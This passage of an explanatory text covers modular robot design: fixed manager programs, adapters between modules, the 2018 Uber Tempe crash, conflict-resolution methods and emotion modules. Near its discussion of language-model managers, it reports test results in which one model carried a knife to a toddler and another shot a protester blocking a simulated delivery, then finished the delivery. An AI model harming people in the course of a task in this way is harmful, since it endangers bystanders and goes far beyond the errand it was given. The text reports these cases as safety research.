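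Large general-purpose networks can be much slower. In the system of Shi and colleagues, the network that outlines objects took 4.4 seconds per call on average and 24.8 seconds at worst. A robot that kept walking at 1.2 m/s would cover more than five metres during an average call. The wait was acceptable for their robots because they mostly handled objects that stayed put. Each scan took about 30 seconds, so the system stored the results to avoid repeating it. These stored results are another source of old data, because someone may move an object after the scan.

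Messages can also arrive on time and in the agreed format but be unlike anything in the receiving module's training. This can happen when the care home replaces the module that sends them. Suppose the walking module learned in a simulator that gave exact positions, and it estimates an obstacle's speed from changes in its position. A new vision module is more accurate on average than the old one, but the positions it reports jump by up to 5 cm from one picture to the next. At ten pictures a second, a stationary chair can appear to be moving at 0.5 m/s, and the robot may swerve unnecessarily.

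*Patronus* (2026) describes a driving system with this weakness. Its planner gets exact positions, speeds and sizes from a simulator, with no delays and no missed objects. It also gets the position of a pedestrian hidden behind a parked truck. The paper says that the system's scores are therefore an upper bound, and that thresholds chosen without noise may be too tight for real sensors. This expectation had not been tested, because adding noise to the simulation was still a planned step. A manager program is less capable than this planner and would have fewer ways to cope with a bad input.

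### Five steps at 90% each

Small losses add up over a task. Suppose the robot gains an arm, and fetching a cup takes five steps: find it, walk to it, grasp it, carry it and put it down. If each step succeeds 90% of the time and failures are independent, the robot completes all five about 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

Retrying helps a great deal. If the robot notices 80% of its failures and tries once more, with the same chance of success as before, each step succeeds with probability

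0.9 + (0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.972

and all five succeed about 87% of the time. The advantage grows with the length of the task. Over twenty steps, the success rate would be 12% without retries and 57% with them.

Two studies give some evidence on whether 80% is realistic. Shi and colleagues had people use video of the trials to check 372 of their system's judgments about whether a step had worked. The system detected 130 of the 166 steps that had really failed, or 78%. It did much worse at recognising the end of a task, and was wrong 22 of the 55 times it judged a task complete. These judgments came from a vision-language model, which the pure design does not have. *UNMAKE* (2026), on a robot that takes electronic devices apart, used something closer to a module, a network trained only to recognise the state of the work. It classified 16 of 18 test images correctly. With so small a sample,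 the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 97%.

The assumption about second attempts looks optimistic. In the logs of Shi and colleagues, 47 of the 63 subtasks that failed at first (75%) later succeeded, by the system's own judgment. Replacing 80% and 90% in the calculation with 78% and 75% lowers the five-step figure from 87% to 81%. A manager program might do worse still, because its fixed rules can only repeat the step or switch to an alternative that an engineer prepared, whereas the language model could rewrite its program between attempts.

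The weakest assumption is that steps fail independently. Suppose the robot never fails in a lit corridor and always fails in a dark one, and one errand in ten takes place in the dark. Each step still succeeds 90% of the time, but so does the whole errand, because all the failures happen on the same dark errands. Retrying doesn't help, since the corridor is still dark. The calculation that assumed independence gave a success rate of 59% without retries, which is too low in this case, and a 28 percentage point improvement from retries, which would not occur.

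If the robot uses the same camera to grasp the cup and to confirm that it is holding it, poor light can cause both a failed grasp and a false report of success. A second vision module that uses the same images is little help as a backup. The scale under the tray is a better check because it registers the weight of a full cup in any light.

Checks of this kind stop an error from spreading. Nie and colleagues' robot confirms the effect of each step before it starts the next. When they tried a learned routine outside the range of situations it covered, it halted as soon as an expected effect failed to appear. But Shi and colleagues found that when a module was consistently wrong in a way their system could not observe, the error carried through to the task.

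### What adapters can repair

In a jointly trained system, a grasping network can learn to compensate for a vision network's errors. If the vision network underestimates distances by 2 cm, the robot misses the cup during training, and the resulting weight changes correct for the error somewhere in the system. Frozen modules can't adjust this way, so with the same 2 cm error, the grasping module will still reach short every time after 300 days.

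Engineers can instead correct the error between the modules with an adapter, a small piece of code or a small network that converts one module's output into something the next can use. The simplest adapters might add 2 cm to every distance or convert positions from the camera's frame to the hips'. Others recalibrate confidence. If an engineer runs the vision module on a thousand labelled pictures and finds that answers scored near 0.9 are right only 75% of the time, the adapter can send 0.75 instead. An adapter can also use a learned correction, like that of Ren and colleagues, but it fits the pure design only if the correction is frozen.

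An adapter can introduce problems of its own. An engineer might steady the chair's jumping position by averaging it over the last five pictures. At ten pictures a second, the average lags the newest picture by 0.2 seconds. At walking speed, that brings back the 24 cm error that the time stamp was supposed to remove, unless the program also corrects for this delay.

Estimating how two modules' errors are linked requires measuring both modules at the same moments. Baral found that 250 such joint samples were enough, in over 92% of repetitions, to bring the coverage of the 95% range within two percentage points of its target. Without joint samples, a program can assume the worst case and add the errors, σ_p + Hσ_v, which gives 0.90 m in the example above. In the simulation, this kept collisions low, at 7.3 per 10,000 with ρ at 0.9, but when the errors tended to cancel, the robot stopped for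 more than twice as long as necessary. For real robots, Baral suggests calibrating the final prediction directly and rechecking it when conditions change.

Nie and colleagues state that each new module in their system needs its own adapter, calibration and validation, while unrelated parts stay as they are. Testing every possible pair of modules would take much more work, because n modules form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10 pairs for five modules and 45 for ten. A good interface is meant to make those tests unnecessary, but problems still arise where modules connect. In one set of eight failed attempts by their system, Nie and colleagues attributed four to inconsistent paths or calibration, two to problems before motion planning and two to the closing of the gripper. Eight attempts are too few to generalise from, but having separate modules at least makes it possible to sort failures this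 way, as the TiPToP team also did.

An adapter cannot restore information that was never in the message. If the vision module sends "chair, 2.4 m" both for an empty chair and for one whose occupant has stretched out a leg, any adapter that reads only this message must treat the two the same way, however much data its designer collects. Fixing this requires changing what the vision module sends or giving the next module another source, such as the raw pictures.

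### The crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber was developing struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software recorded. The car had a motion planner and a human supervisor, so it was more elaborate than the pure design. But part of the failure was a fixed rule connecting the step that classified an object to the step that predicted its path, and a modular robot could easily contain the same rule.

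The software predicted an object's path from a typical goal for its class and from its tracking history, meaning the places where the sensors had already detected it. It assumed, for example, that a vehicle in a traffic lane would probably continue along it. Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using that history and treated the object as new. Objects in the class "other" had no goal, and the software assumed they would stay where they were.

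The woman with her bicycle did not fit neatly into any class, and the classification kept changing.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
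| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, collision imminent |

The car reported no sensor faults, and it tracked her from first detection until the crash. Her successive positions showed her crossing the road towards the car's lane, but each time her label changed, the path predictor could no longer use the earlier positions. At 5.2 seconds the software could not determine a velocity for the new object and predicted that it would stay still, confusing "unknown" with "zero" as described above. Even when a label lasted long enough to build up some history, the goal attached to it led the software to predict that she would move along the lane instead of across it.

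The delay left the software too little time to stop the car. It recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated from braking tests that a driver could have stopped short of her by braking fully about two seconds before impact.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep all of an object's previous positions when its classification changes. The object number in the care-home robot's message serves the same purpose, staying at 17 whether the label is "person" or "trolley". In Uber's own simulation of the crash, newer software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the woman. The simulation does not show how much keeping the history helped, because the newer software also correctly classified her as a pedestrian and allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The old version did not assign such pedestrians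 a goal of crossing, although Uber's test drivers routinely encountered them.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention, not the lost history, as the probable cause. She was supposed to watch the road but looked down towards her phone for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

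They also blamed Uber's weak safety culture for several contributing failures. The company had not properly assessed the risks of its software's known limits, had cut the crew from two people to one, and rarely checked recordings of its operators. Other contributing factors were that the pedestrian was crossing away from a crosswalk, with a level of methamphetamine in her blood that strongly indicated impairment, and that Arizona's transport department did too little to oversee such tests.

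Other design decisions mattered only after the software had detected the danger. To avoid braking for false alarms, Uber had programmed the car to delay emergency braking for one second without alerting the operator. After that, it would brake hard only if doing so could prevent a collision, not just make one less severe. The car therefore planned a gradual slowdown, sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, and hit her at 39 mph. Better messages between the modules would have let the software detect the danger earlier, but they would not have changed these rules.

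Volvo built the car with its own emergency braking system, which Uber switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, the car with this system on avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. According to Uber and Volvo, the two systems did not run together because their radars used the same frequencies and because the brake module could not assign priority if both sent it a braking command.

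## How the manager program decides which module acts

Conflicting commands, like the two that Uber's brake module could not rank, are common in a robot built from modules. While the care-home robot carries water to room 4, one rule may command the legs to keep walking, another to stop beside a crying resident, and another to turn back to the charger. The manager program has to settle such conflicts, and its method matters. In an experiment described below, changing one line of the manager made the same modules succeed eight times as often.

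### What "no intelligence" means

A manager program counts as non-intelligent if it does not learn, does not predict the results of its choices, and follows rules that a person can list and check.

A thermostat that turns the heating on below 19°C and off above 21°C meets the definition, even though it stores a little information: whether the heating is on. A thermostat that learns when the residents get up does not, because its rules in March depend on what happened in February.

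A large rule table is harder to classify. It might have thousands of rows, each giving the right choice for one combination of circumstances. It does no learning or prediction while it runs, and an engineer can read any row. But someone may have produced it by running a planning program on every situation beforehand and recording the answers, in which case perhaps nobody knows why a particular row sends the robot to the laundry. Such a table is hard to check, though simple to run, and it belongs in the pure design only if a person can explain every row.

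Shen and colleagues' planner doesn't meet the definition of a simple manager program because it predicts what each possible movement would lead to. A program that searches a floor plan for the shortest route does the same on a small scale, so it is a borderline case. The care-home robot doesn't need such a search because its installer typed the routes in. A language model is well outside the definition because its behaviour comes from training, it can anticipate consequences, and nobody can list its rules even if its weights are frozen.

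A newer question is whether a program written by a language model counts as a manager program. In *FrankenBot* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a vision-language model writes a robot arm's control program at the start of each task, including fixed checks for likely mishaps. The checks are ordinary code that a person could read, but the arm starts running them straight away. Such a program would qualify if an engineer kept it, checked it and used it unchanged.

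### Priorities, states, trees and averages

The simplest way to settle a conflict is a ranked list. For the care-home robot it might look like this:

```
every 0.1 seconds:
    if a person is closer than 1 m:   stop
    else if distress is above 0.8:    stop, reassure, page the nurse
    else if battery is below 20%:     walk to the charger
    else:                             walk to the next point on the route
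```

The program goes down the list and applies the first rule that fits. Brooks built the ranking into the wiring of his robots instead. A higher layer could tap a wire that carried a lower layer's messages and replace them, which he called suppression, or block them, which he called inhibition. Brooks explains that in later versions each takeover expired after two ticks of the robot's clock, or 0.08 seconds on most of his machines, unless the higher layer kept sending messages. If the higher layer crashed, the layer below therefore regained control almost at once. A manager program can copy this by ignoring any request that its module has not recently renewed.

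A ranked list goes wrong when the best order depends on the situation. For example, if the battery drops to 19% when the robot is five metres from room 4, the robot turns round and goes to the charger without delivering the water. The installer can add an exception for nearly finished errands, but then needs another for when the corridor is blocked during one.

A finite-state machine suits jobs with a definite sequence. The robot is always in exactly one named state, and the program lists the events that move it to another:

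```
TO_PANTRY:   at the dispenser        -> FILL
FILL:        scale shows a full cup  -> TO_ROOM_4
TO_ROOM_4:   at room 4               -> GREET
any state:   distress above 0.8      -> COMFORT
COMFORT:     nurse taps "done"       -> ?
```

The question mark shows the typical weakness of a state machine. After comforting someone, the robot should return to whatever it was doing, but the state machine doesn't record that unless the engineer makes it do so. If the engineer replaces the question mark with TO_PANTRY, the robot goes to fetch a second cup even when the first is still on its tray. A missing transition can also trap the robot. If the dispenser runs dry, the scale never shows a full cup and the robot stays in FILL until someone notices. Twenty states have 380 possible transitions between them (20 × 19), and the engineer has to decide which ones should exist.

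Behaviour trees, which game programmers popularised and roboticists adopted, organise the same job by goals and ways of reaching them:

```
do these in order:
    make sure there is a cup on the tray
        (if not: walk to the pantry, then wait for a full cup)
    make sure the robot is at room 4
        (if not: walk to room 4)
    play the greeting
```

The program starts again from the top many times a second, and each part reports success, failure or "still running". If a resident takes the cup off the tray halfway down the corridor, the first test fails and the robot returns to the pantry, even though nobody wrote a rule for that case. This constant rechecking can also cause mistakes. When the robot steps over a door sill, the tray may bounce and the scale may read zero for a tenth of a second, so the program sends the robot back for water it already has. Requiring the scale to read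 zero for two seconds before the test fails would prevent this.

Wang and colleagues tested their robot arm with and without a tree, over three sets of ten attempts at stacking blocks. The control programs averaged 58 lines with the tree and 112 without it. The success rate was 70% with the tree and 63% without, a difference smaller than the variation between sets. Their tree also allowed jumps from any point to any other, which makes it partly a finite-state machine, and a language model wrote its contents. The result still supports the usual reason for using trees, that they make long programs shorter and easier to read.

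The remaining method averages commands instead of choosing between them. Allen, Brooks's first robot, treated each sonar echo as a push away from an obstacle, with a strength that fell with the square of the distance, and added up the pushes to get a direction. Another layer picked a random heading every ten seconds or so and added it to the sum. The robot therefore never moved in exactly the direction the upper layers commanded, so they had to measure where it had actually gone and send corrections.

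Averaging fails badly when two commands are each sensible but a compromise between them is not. Suppose a trolley stands three metres ahead. One module steers 30° left, where there is more room, and another steers 30° right, towards room 4. With equal weights the average is 0°, and the robot drives straight into the trolley. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 give 6° to the left, which shifts the robot only about 30 cm by the time it reaches the trolley, so it probably still hits it. Pushes and pulls can also cancel. If the goal pulls with a strength of 1 and the trolley pushes with a strength of 1/d², where d is the distance in metres, the robot stops one metre from the trolley with open floor on both sides. Allen's random headings would tend to free it, but the sudden turns could spill a full cup if the robot were carrying one.

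Averaging is safe when every command between two acceptable ones is also acceptable, as with walking speeds on an empty floor. A sensible manager program would mix the methods. It could put the rules for stopping in a ranked list, use a finite-state machine or a tree for the errand, and take the lower of two requested speeds rather than their average.

### When a module should give up control

All these methods need to know when a module has finished. The options framework, which comes from reinforcement learning, makes this part of the definition of a skill. An option has three components:

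o = (I, π, β)

I is the set of states in which the skill may start, π is the policy that runs it, and β(s) is the probability that it ends in state s. In a manager program, the termination condition β is normally a yes-or-no test.

For "walk to the dispenser", the initiation set I might include any state in which the robot is upright and knows its position. The policy π is the walking module with the speeds it receives, and the termination probability β becomes 1 when the robot is within half a metre of the dispenser. A careful engineer would also end the skill after 30 seconds without progress, so that a blocked corridor doesn't leave the robot marching on the spot.

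The framework also shows that a hand-over works only if the next skill can start from every state in which the previous one can end. If "walk to the dispenser" can end with the robot facing the wall, and "wait for a full cup" requires the tray to be under the spout, each skill may pass its own tests while the errand fails. Qin and colleagues cite methods that train skills in a chain so that each ends where the next can begin. Figure instead removed most hand-overs with Helix 02.

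Some learned policies have no termination condition. *MAESTRO* can call a vision-language-action model as a tool, but that model keeps issuing movements until something stops it. Shi and colleagues run a second network beside it that checks the scene about twice a second and interrupts when the job is done or needs a new plan. In *Pixel* (2026), a mobile robot system, each skill has a description of how the finished job should look, and a vision-language model compares camera images with that description about every six seconds. Checking every six seconds may be enough for tidying a table, but the care-home robot could walk seven metres between checks.

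### Four policies on a timer

Qin and colleagues accidentally tested a manager with no termination condition. In their task, two simulated arms fit a peg into a hole in a plate. Each attempt lasted 500 steps and succeeded only if the peg was in place at the last step. The manager divided the attempt into eight windows of about 62 steps. It gave control to four modules in turn, labelled reach, grasp, lift and place, and then repeated the sequence.

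The system's documentation described these modules as specialists in four phases of the task. The team read the code and found that training had never used these labels. Each module had learned the whole task on its own, so the experiment compared one complete policy with four complete policies that took turns.

To make the comparison fair, the single policy got 200,000 simulated steps per round of training and each of the four modules got 50,000, so both arrangements had the same total practice. The comparison covered the first eight rounds of four runs with different random seeds, with 30 test attempts after each round. A third arrangement used the same four-module set-up, but a small network chose the module. The network had learned to imitate the timetable from the situations in which each module normally had control.

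| Who controlled the arms | Success in the best round, mean of four runs | Attempts that got the peg in at some point | Of those, share with the peg still in at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| One policy throughout | 95.0% | 68.8% | 73.4% |
| Four policies, network choosing | 14.2% | 24.4% | 11.9% |
| Four policies, timer choosing | 3.3% | 28.0% | 2.3% |

The timed system scored 3.3%, or one success in 30 attempts, in the best round of all four runs. It got the peg into the hole in more than a quarter of attempts, but then nearly always lost it again. The module that had inserted the peg gave up control when its time window ended. The next module had learned to solve the task from the beginning, and nothing in its training required it to preserve a peg that another module had put in place.

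The arrangement in which a network chose the module gives the fairest comparison with the single policy, because the two systems differed only in the number of modules. Three of its four runs did no better than 6.7%, while the fourth reached 43.3%. A network that imitates a timetable imperfectly sometimes leaves a successful module in control, which the timetable can never do.

The team then tested the explanation directly. They took the timed system's finished modules, did no further training, and changed the rule so that once the peg was in, the module in control kept it until the end. In 120 attempts with the timer, the peg went in 58 times and stayed in 4 times. In 120 attempts with the new rule, it went in 56 times and stayed in 32 times. Success rose from 3.3% to 26.7%, and it improved in every run. (This 3.3% comes from a separate test of the final modules and matches the earlier figure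 by coincidence.)

The second test is more convincing for a builder of modular robots. In the first, each of the four modules had only a quarter of the single policy's practice, so weaker modules could explain part of the gap. In the second, the modules were identical and got the peg in about equally often, so the results differed only in what happened afterwards. With the new rule, the peg still came out in 24 of 56 attempts.

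These results do not show that modular robots fail in general. Qin and colleagues used one task and one training method, and they point out that they did not test modules trained for separate parts of a job, like those in the care-home robot. The timer can also score above 3.3%. Its best scores in separate runs of 20 rounds were 23.3%, 70.0% and 73.3%. But the timer was simple and easy to inspect, as the pure design requires, and inspection would still have missed its one defect, which was that it took no account of the peg.

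The new rule checked the peg's position, which is easy in a simulator because the exact position of everything is available. A real manager program would need a sensor or vision module to detect that the peg was in, and a wrong reading would keep the wrong module in control. The care-home robot should use a timer only as a backup. It should leave the pantry when the scale shows a full cup, and call for help if that has not happened after two minutes.

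### Rapid switching

A termination condition can also trigger too often. Suppose the robot follows a resident down the corridor at the same pace, about a metre behind. The rule says to stop for anyone closer than one metre, and the vision module's distances are wrong by up to 5 cm either way. At ten readings a second, the robot might behave like this:

| Distance reported (m) | 1.02 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 1.04 | 0.96 | 1.01 |
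|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, at 1.0 m | walk | stop | walk | stop | walk | stop | walk |
| Stop below 1.0 m, walk above 1.2 m | walk | stop | stop | stop | stop | stop | stop |

With one threshold, the command changes six times in 0.6 seconds. A wheeled robot would shudder, and a two-legged one might fall because it would keep abandoning steps halfway. No module is at fault, and each command follows the rule.

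The cure is to use two thresholds, as the thermostat does:

```
if walking and distance < 1.0 m:   stop
if stopped and distance > 1.2 m:   walk
```

Between the thresholds, the robot continues what it was doing, which engineers call hysteresis. The gap between them has to be wider than the range of the errors. The readings for a motionless person could span 10 cm, so a gap of 20 cm is enough. If the care home later installs a vision module with errors of 15 cm either way, the readings could span 30 cm and the switching could return.

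The robot's own actions can cause the same problem even without measurement errors. If the robot goes to the charger when its battery falls below 20% and returns to work at 20%, it charges for a moment, leaves, drops below 20% and turns back. It could spend the whole day walking to and from the charger. Letting it leave only at 80% solves this.

Another option is to make the robot keep each decision for a minimum time, such as two seconds. This delay is acceptable before the robot starts walking but dangerous when it needs to stop, because a person may step in front of it just after it sets off.

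### Waiting forever

Two thresholds can leave the robot stuck. If the resident sits down on a bench 1.1 metres from the robot, the distance stays below 1.2 metres, and the robot stands there until the resident gets up. It needs another rule, such as backing away or paging the nurse after 30 seconds.

A deadlock occurs when two parts of a system each wait for the other, so neither can proceed. This can happen in the care-home robot if a cautious installer adds a rule that the legs must not move while the robot's position is unknown. The robot works out its position from markers on the walls. If a crowd of visitors has turned it to face a blank stretch of wall, it has to turn its body to find a marker. The vision module then cannot report a position until the legs move, and the legs cannot move until the module reports a position. Each requirement is sensible on its own. Allowing the robot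 to turn slowly on the spot when its position is unknown would break the deadlock.

Deadlock can arise in more ways in buildings because several machines share the same space. Suppose a delivery robot is in the lift and needs the narrow corridor outside, while a cleaning machine in the corridor needs the lift. Neither can move until the other does. The standard remedy is to make every machine reserve shared spaces in the same order, in this case the lift before the corridor. While the delivery robot holds the lift, the cleaning machine then cannot enter the corridor on its way there, so the robot can get out. Time limits also help, but if both machines back off after ten seconds and try again at the same moment, they may keep blocking each other. Having each machine wait for a random time before retrying avoids this.

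Starvation affects only the less important jobs. Suppose each errand takes eight minutes, a new one arrives every seven, and the robot checks its cameras only when it has nothing else to do. It never checks them, and its distance readings slowly drift. The staff may not notice for weeks, because the robot is busy and seems to be working normally. Brooks's toy cars had a harmless form of this problem, because the wandering layer had no effect while a car had something to chase.

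The usual way to keep a low-priority job from waiting forever is to raise its priority while it waits. If errands have priority 5 and the camera check starts at 2 and gains 1 for every hour of waiting, it moves ahead of new errands after three hours. An emotion module can also change priorities, for example by moving a distressed resident up the queue. The rules that stop the robot must stay outside this scheme, because otherwise a camera check that has waited all week could outrank stopping for a person.

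### Too many cases to write down

Each of these remedies adds a rule, and rules interact. Suppose a robot has six modules, each with four modes, such as off, starting, running and faulty. It then has 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations of modes, and a seventh module brings the total to 16,384. At one minute per combination, an engineer could review all 4,096 in about 68 hours. But the robot can in principle move from any combination to any other, so there are nearly 17 million possible changes.

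Most combinations of module modes never happen, but it is hard to predict which ones will. The ranked list described earlier covers every combination, though its author probably considered only a dozen. One practical compromise is to test every pair of modes from different modules. Six modules with four modes each form 15 pairs of modules, and each pair has 16 combinations of modes, so there are 240 to test. One test run can cover 15 of them. These tests find faults that involve two modules, such as a walking module that starts while the vision module is still restarting, but they can miss faults that require three.

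Counting modes leaves out situations caused by the outside world. Wang and colleagues had their robot arm do five household tasks ten times each and recorded 110 mishaps, or 2.2 per attempt. They then caused mishaps deliberately and compared several ways of recovering. The simplest was to go back one step and try again, which any manager program could do. Another was to ask a large vision-language model for a new plan after every mishap. Their own system used fixed checks first, then a small language model, and the large model only as a last resort.

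| Kind of mishap | Share of the 110 | Go back one step | Always ask the large model | Fixed checks first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable, such as a nudged object | 69% | 45%, 0.8 s | 97%, 11.6 s | 97%, 0.3 s |
| Recoverable, such as a slipping grip | 22% | 25%, 4.7 s | 90%, 15.5 s | 90%, 3.0 s |
| Complex, such as two tasks in conflict | 9% | 3% | 60%, 31.0 s | 78%, 20.9 s |

The percentages are the share of mishaps from which the arm recovered, and the times are the average delay. They are best read as approximate, because the paper gives ten trials for each type of mishap, and ten trials cannot produce some of its rates, such as 92%.

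Fixed rules recovered from the common mishaps as often as the large model did, and almost 40 times faster. The definition partly explains this success, because the team classed a mishap as predictable if predefined rules could quickly detect and correct it. The rules were also better tailored than a care home's would be, because the vision-language model wrote new ones for every task. The team concluded that such checks work well in simple cases but that "their fixed logic struggles with complex real-world situations".

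These figures allow a rough estimate of how often a manager program with good fixed rules and no language model would recover from mishaps. If it recovered from 97% of predictable mishaps and could only go back a step after the others, it would recover from about 73% of all mishaps, compared with 94% for the full system. In an attempt with two independent mishaps, it would recover from both 53% of the time, compared with 88% for the full system. A robot that pages a person whenever none of its rules apply could close much of that gap if someone is nearby.

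### Why recent robots use a language model as manager

Many recent systems use a vision-language model as the manager, mainly because writing rules for every case is difficult. Such a model can handle situations that no engineer listed and requests that don't appear on any touchscreen. In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked a humanoid robot in an unfamiliar kitchen, "I forgot my medicine, can you get it for me?" The medicine was out of sight in a drawer. GPT Astra, the model in charge, used images saved during an earlier exploration to work out which drawer to open, then called separate skills for navigating, opening drawers and picking things up. The care-home robot could do this only if its installer had typed in "medicine" and the right drawer. Huh and colleagues show two kitchen demonstrations without success rates, and some clips of single skills are sped up, so the project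 shows what is possible but provides little evidence of how reliable the system is.

A language model can also repair a plan instead of repeating it. In one trial by Shi and colleagues, a robot failed to grasp a whiteboard eraser. The model compared the image with the robot's readings, changed one line of its program to lower the hand, and succeeded on the next try. But a capable manager does not make up for poor modules. When the team removed the added tools for perception, grasping and geometry but kept the model and its supporting code, average progress fell from 76.9% to 32.3%. Removing the supporting code caused a similar drop.

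Another advantage is that the manager can request information, so it depends less on what the interface already provides. In *HITCH* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model chooses points in a humanoid's camera image and receives their 3D positions. Without this ability, the model solved 2.8% of episodes in SIMPLE, a simulated test. With it, and with training on five other kinds of task, the model solved 51%, and five examples of each test task raised that to 95%. On a real robot, it completed 13 of 20 carrying attempts and 6 of 10 walks to a goal.

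The ability to look at camera images as well as labels could matter a great deal in a building. In *HomeLoop* (2026), a simulated home, an AI agent can ask a perception service what a camera shows, and the service returns labels for objects and people. No label covers fire, smoke or water on the floor, so a manager program that reads only labels would do nothing about a kitchen fire, however well its rules were written. The agent can also look at the picture. Connecting a smoke alarm to the manager program would be a simpler remedy, but the designers would have to anticipate the need for one.

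The most obvious drawback is slowness. The model in *HITCH* takes seconds over each decision and receives no new information until its last command has finished. If the robot's hand is about to knock a cup off the table, the model can't react in time. A separate network, running fifty times a second, controls the movement and keeps the robot balanced. Lu and colleagues also gave this network extra training on the kinds of command it would receive, so the system is partway towards joint training. The slowness may be temporary. In *HumanCLAW* (2026), a vision-language model chooses a new skill for a simulated body in less than a second. That is still too slow for a rule that has to stop the legs when a resident steps out of a doorway.

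The more lasting problem is that nobody can list what the manager will do. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. The models nearly always behaved well when the situation was described in text, but often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in it. The smaller model Haiku 5.5 carried a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 simulations. The team designed the tests to expose failures, so this rate does not estimate how often it would happen in a real home.

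A manager program might also take the knife to the playroom. If its table contained "knife" and "playroom", it would make the delivery every time, because the program contains no information about toddlers. Its advantage is that an inspector can read the table beforehand and delete "knife".

Language models can also do things that have nothing to do with the errand. *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) tested models in charge of a simulated delivery robot with several tools, including a gun. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the entrance in 21 of 30 runs and then continued the delivery. Three of the five models never shot anyone in any scene. The choice of model is therefore very important, but an inspector could learn how a model treats protesters only from trials, because there is no written rule to read. With a manager program, the robot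 could fire only if someone had written a rule for firing.

Several systems have the model choose from a preset list of options. In *Being-0* (2025), a model controls a humanoid by choosing from a library of skills, and an ordinary procedure carries out a skill such as walking towards an object. *Pixel* gives conventional code more control. Its model can propose a task, answer a question or decline a request, always in a fixed format. A local program checks each reply before running any skill, and it waits at most eight seconds for a plan and four for a progress check.

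A care home could use the same division of labour. The language model would choose the next errand from an approved list, while fixed rules for stopping, charging and calling the nurse would run ten times a second and override it. An inspector could then list everything the robot can do, but not predict when it will do each thing. That would rule out the gun, but it would not prevent the robot from taking a permitted object to the wrong person.

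## What an emotion module does and how it can go wrong

An installer sets the priorities in a manager program as numbers. Without an emotion module, they stay the same whether the corridor is quiet or full of people running. An emotion module can change them while the robot works, which gives a simple manager some of the flexibility that a language model would provide. Engineers also use the term "emotion module" for modules that read or display emotion, which support quite different claims about whether a robot has feelings.

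### Reading, showing and having a state

A recognition module takes in a face or a voice and outputs a label or a number, such as the care-home robot's distress number. That number indicates only that the person's face and voice resemble examples that somebody labelled "distressed". It is not evidence that the robot has feelings.

A display module turns a command into a smile, a posture or a tone of voice. The simplest case is a loudspeaker that plays a recorded sob. A display gives information about the rest of the machine only if a designer has connected it to another part.

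An internal state is one or more numbers in the module's running state that events raise or lower and that change what the robot does next. If a high fear level makes the robot back away and a low one does not, "the robot is afraid" is a fair shorthand for how it will behave, but the behaviour doesn't show whether the robot feels anything. Some philosophers think the right functional organisation is enough for feeling. They would look for that organisation in an internal state rather than in a recogniser or a display, though a single decaying number seems unlikely to qualify even by their standards.

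The care-home robot's emotion module combines all three, but so far its mood level affects only the robot's voice. The mood level would have much more influence if it also determined which errand comes next.

### Emotion as an interrupt

The idea that emotion sets priorities has a long history in computing. Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, considered a mind that can do only a few things at a time. Such a mind can queue its goals as long as nothing is urgent. To survive where urgent problems arise, it also needs a process that keeps watch during the main task and can interrupt it. Simon listed three triggers: sudden events such as a loud noise, bodily needs such as hunger, and alarming memories. He identified this interrupt mechanism with emotion. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) developed a related theory in which emotions accompany interruptions and conflicts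 among goals.

Simon was explaining human behaviour, but by his account the line of code that halts the care-home robot's legs when distress passes 0.8 is already a rudimentary emotion. An interrupt doesn't need its own network, but an emotion module adds an emotion level that lasts after the event and can build up.

Simon also described how interrupts go wrong. A strong stimulus that persists can keep interrupting the response to it, so no organised response happens. Beginners often overcorrect, which causes a new interruption. People overcome much of this through practice, which a frozen module doesn't get. For example, a novice cyclist keeps breaking off a conversation to watch the road, while a skilled one can talk and ride.

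### Kismet's drives and appraisals

Robots with needs of some kind go back decades. Arkin describes a series of robots with hunger, fear and attachment, modelled on the sowbug, the praying mantis and more complex animals. Porcino (2026) recalls in *Synthetic Intelligence* that in 1990 researchers at the toy company Bandai designed a small robot pet whose hunger, fatigue, curiosity and happiness modulated a neural network. The project led to the Tamagotchi.

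The best-known example is Kismet, an expressive robot head that Cynthia Breazeal built at MIT. It had drives for company, toys and rest, each of which could be under-satisfied, satisfied or overwhelmed. The active drive helped determine what an event meant, so a colourful toy was welcome when Kismet needed stimulation but unwelcome when it needed company.

Breazeal (2003) describes what happened when someone shook a toy close to Kismet's face:

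1. A hand-written detector combined the toy's size, speed and distance and reported a threat.
2. The appraisal stage tagged the threat with three numbers, each on a scale from −1250 to 1250. Arousal was 1200 (very exciting), valence −1000 (very unpleasant) and stance −1000 (keep away).
3. Each emotion compared the tags with its own profile. Sorrow and anger matched some of them, but only fear matched all three.
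4. The program calculated an activation level for each emotion, and the highest one won.
5. Kismet's face showed fear. If the toy kept coming, the robot closed its eyes and turned its head away.

The activation level had four parts:

activation = E + B + P − d

E is how strongly the emotion matches current events, and B is a constant that makes the emotion easier or harder to trigger. P is a bonus for an already active emotion, which keeps the robot from switching rapidly between two emotions. The decay term, d, brings the level back down within seconds. Breazeal set B, P and d by trial and error.

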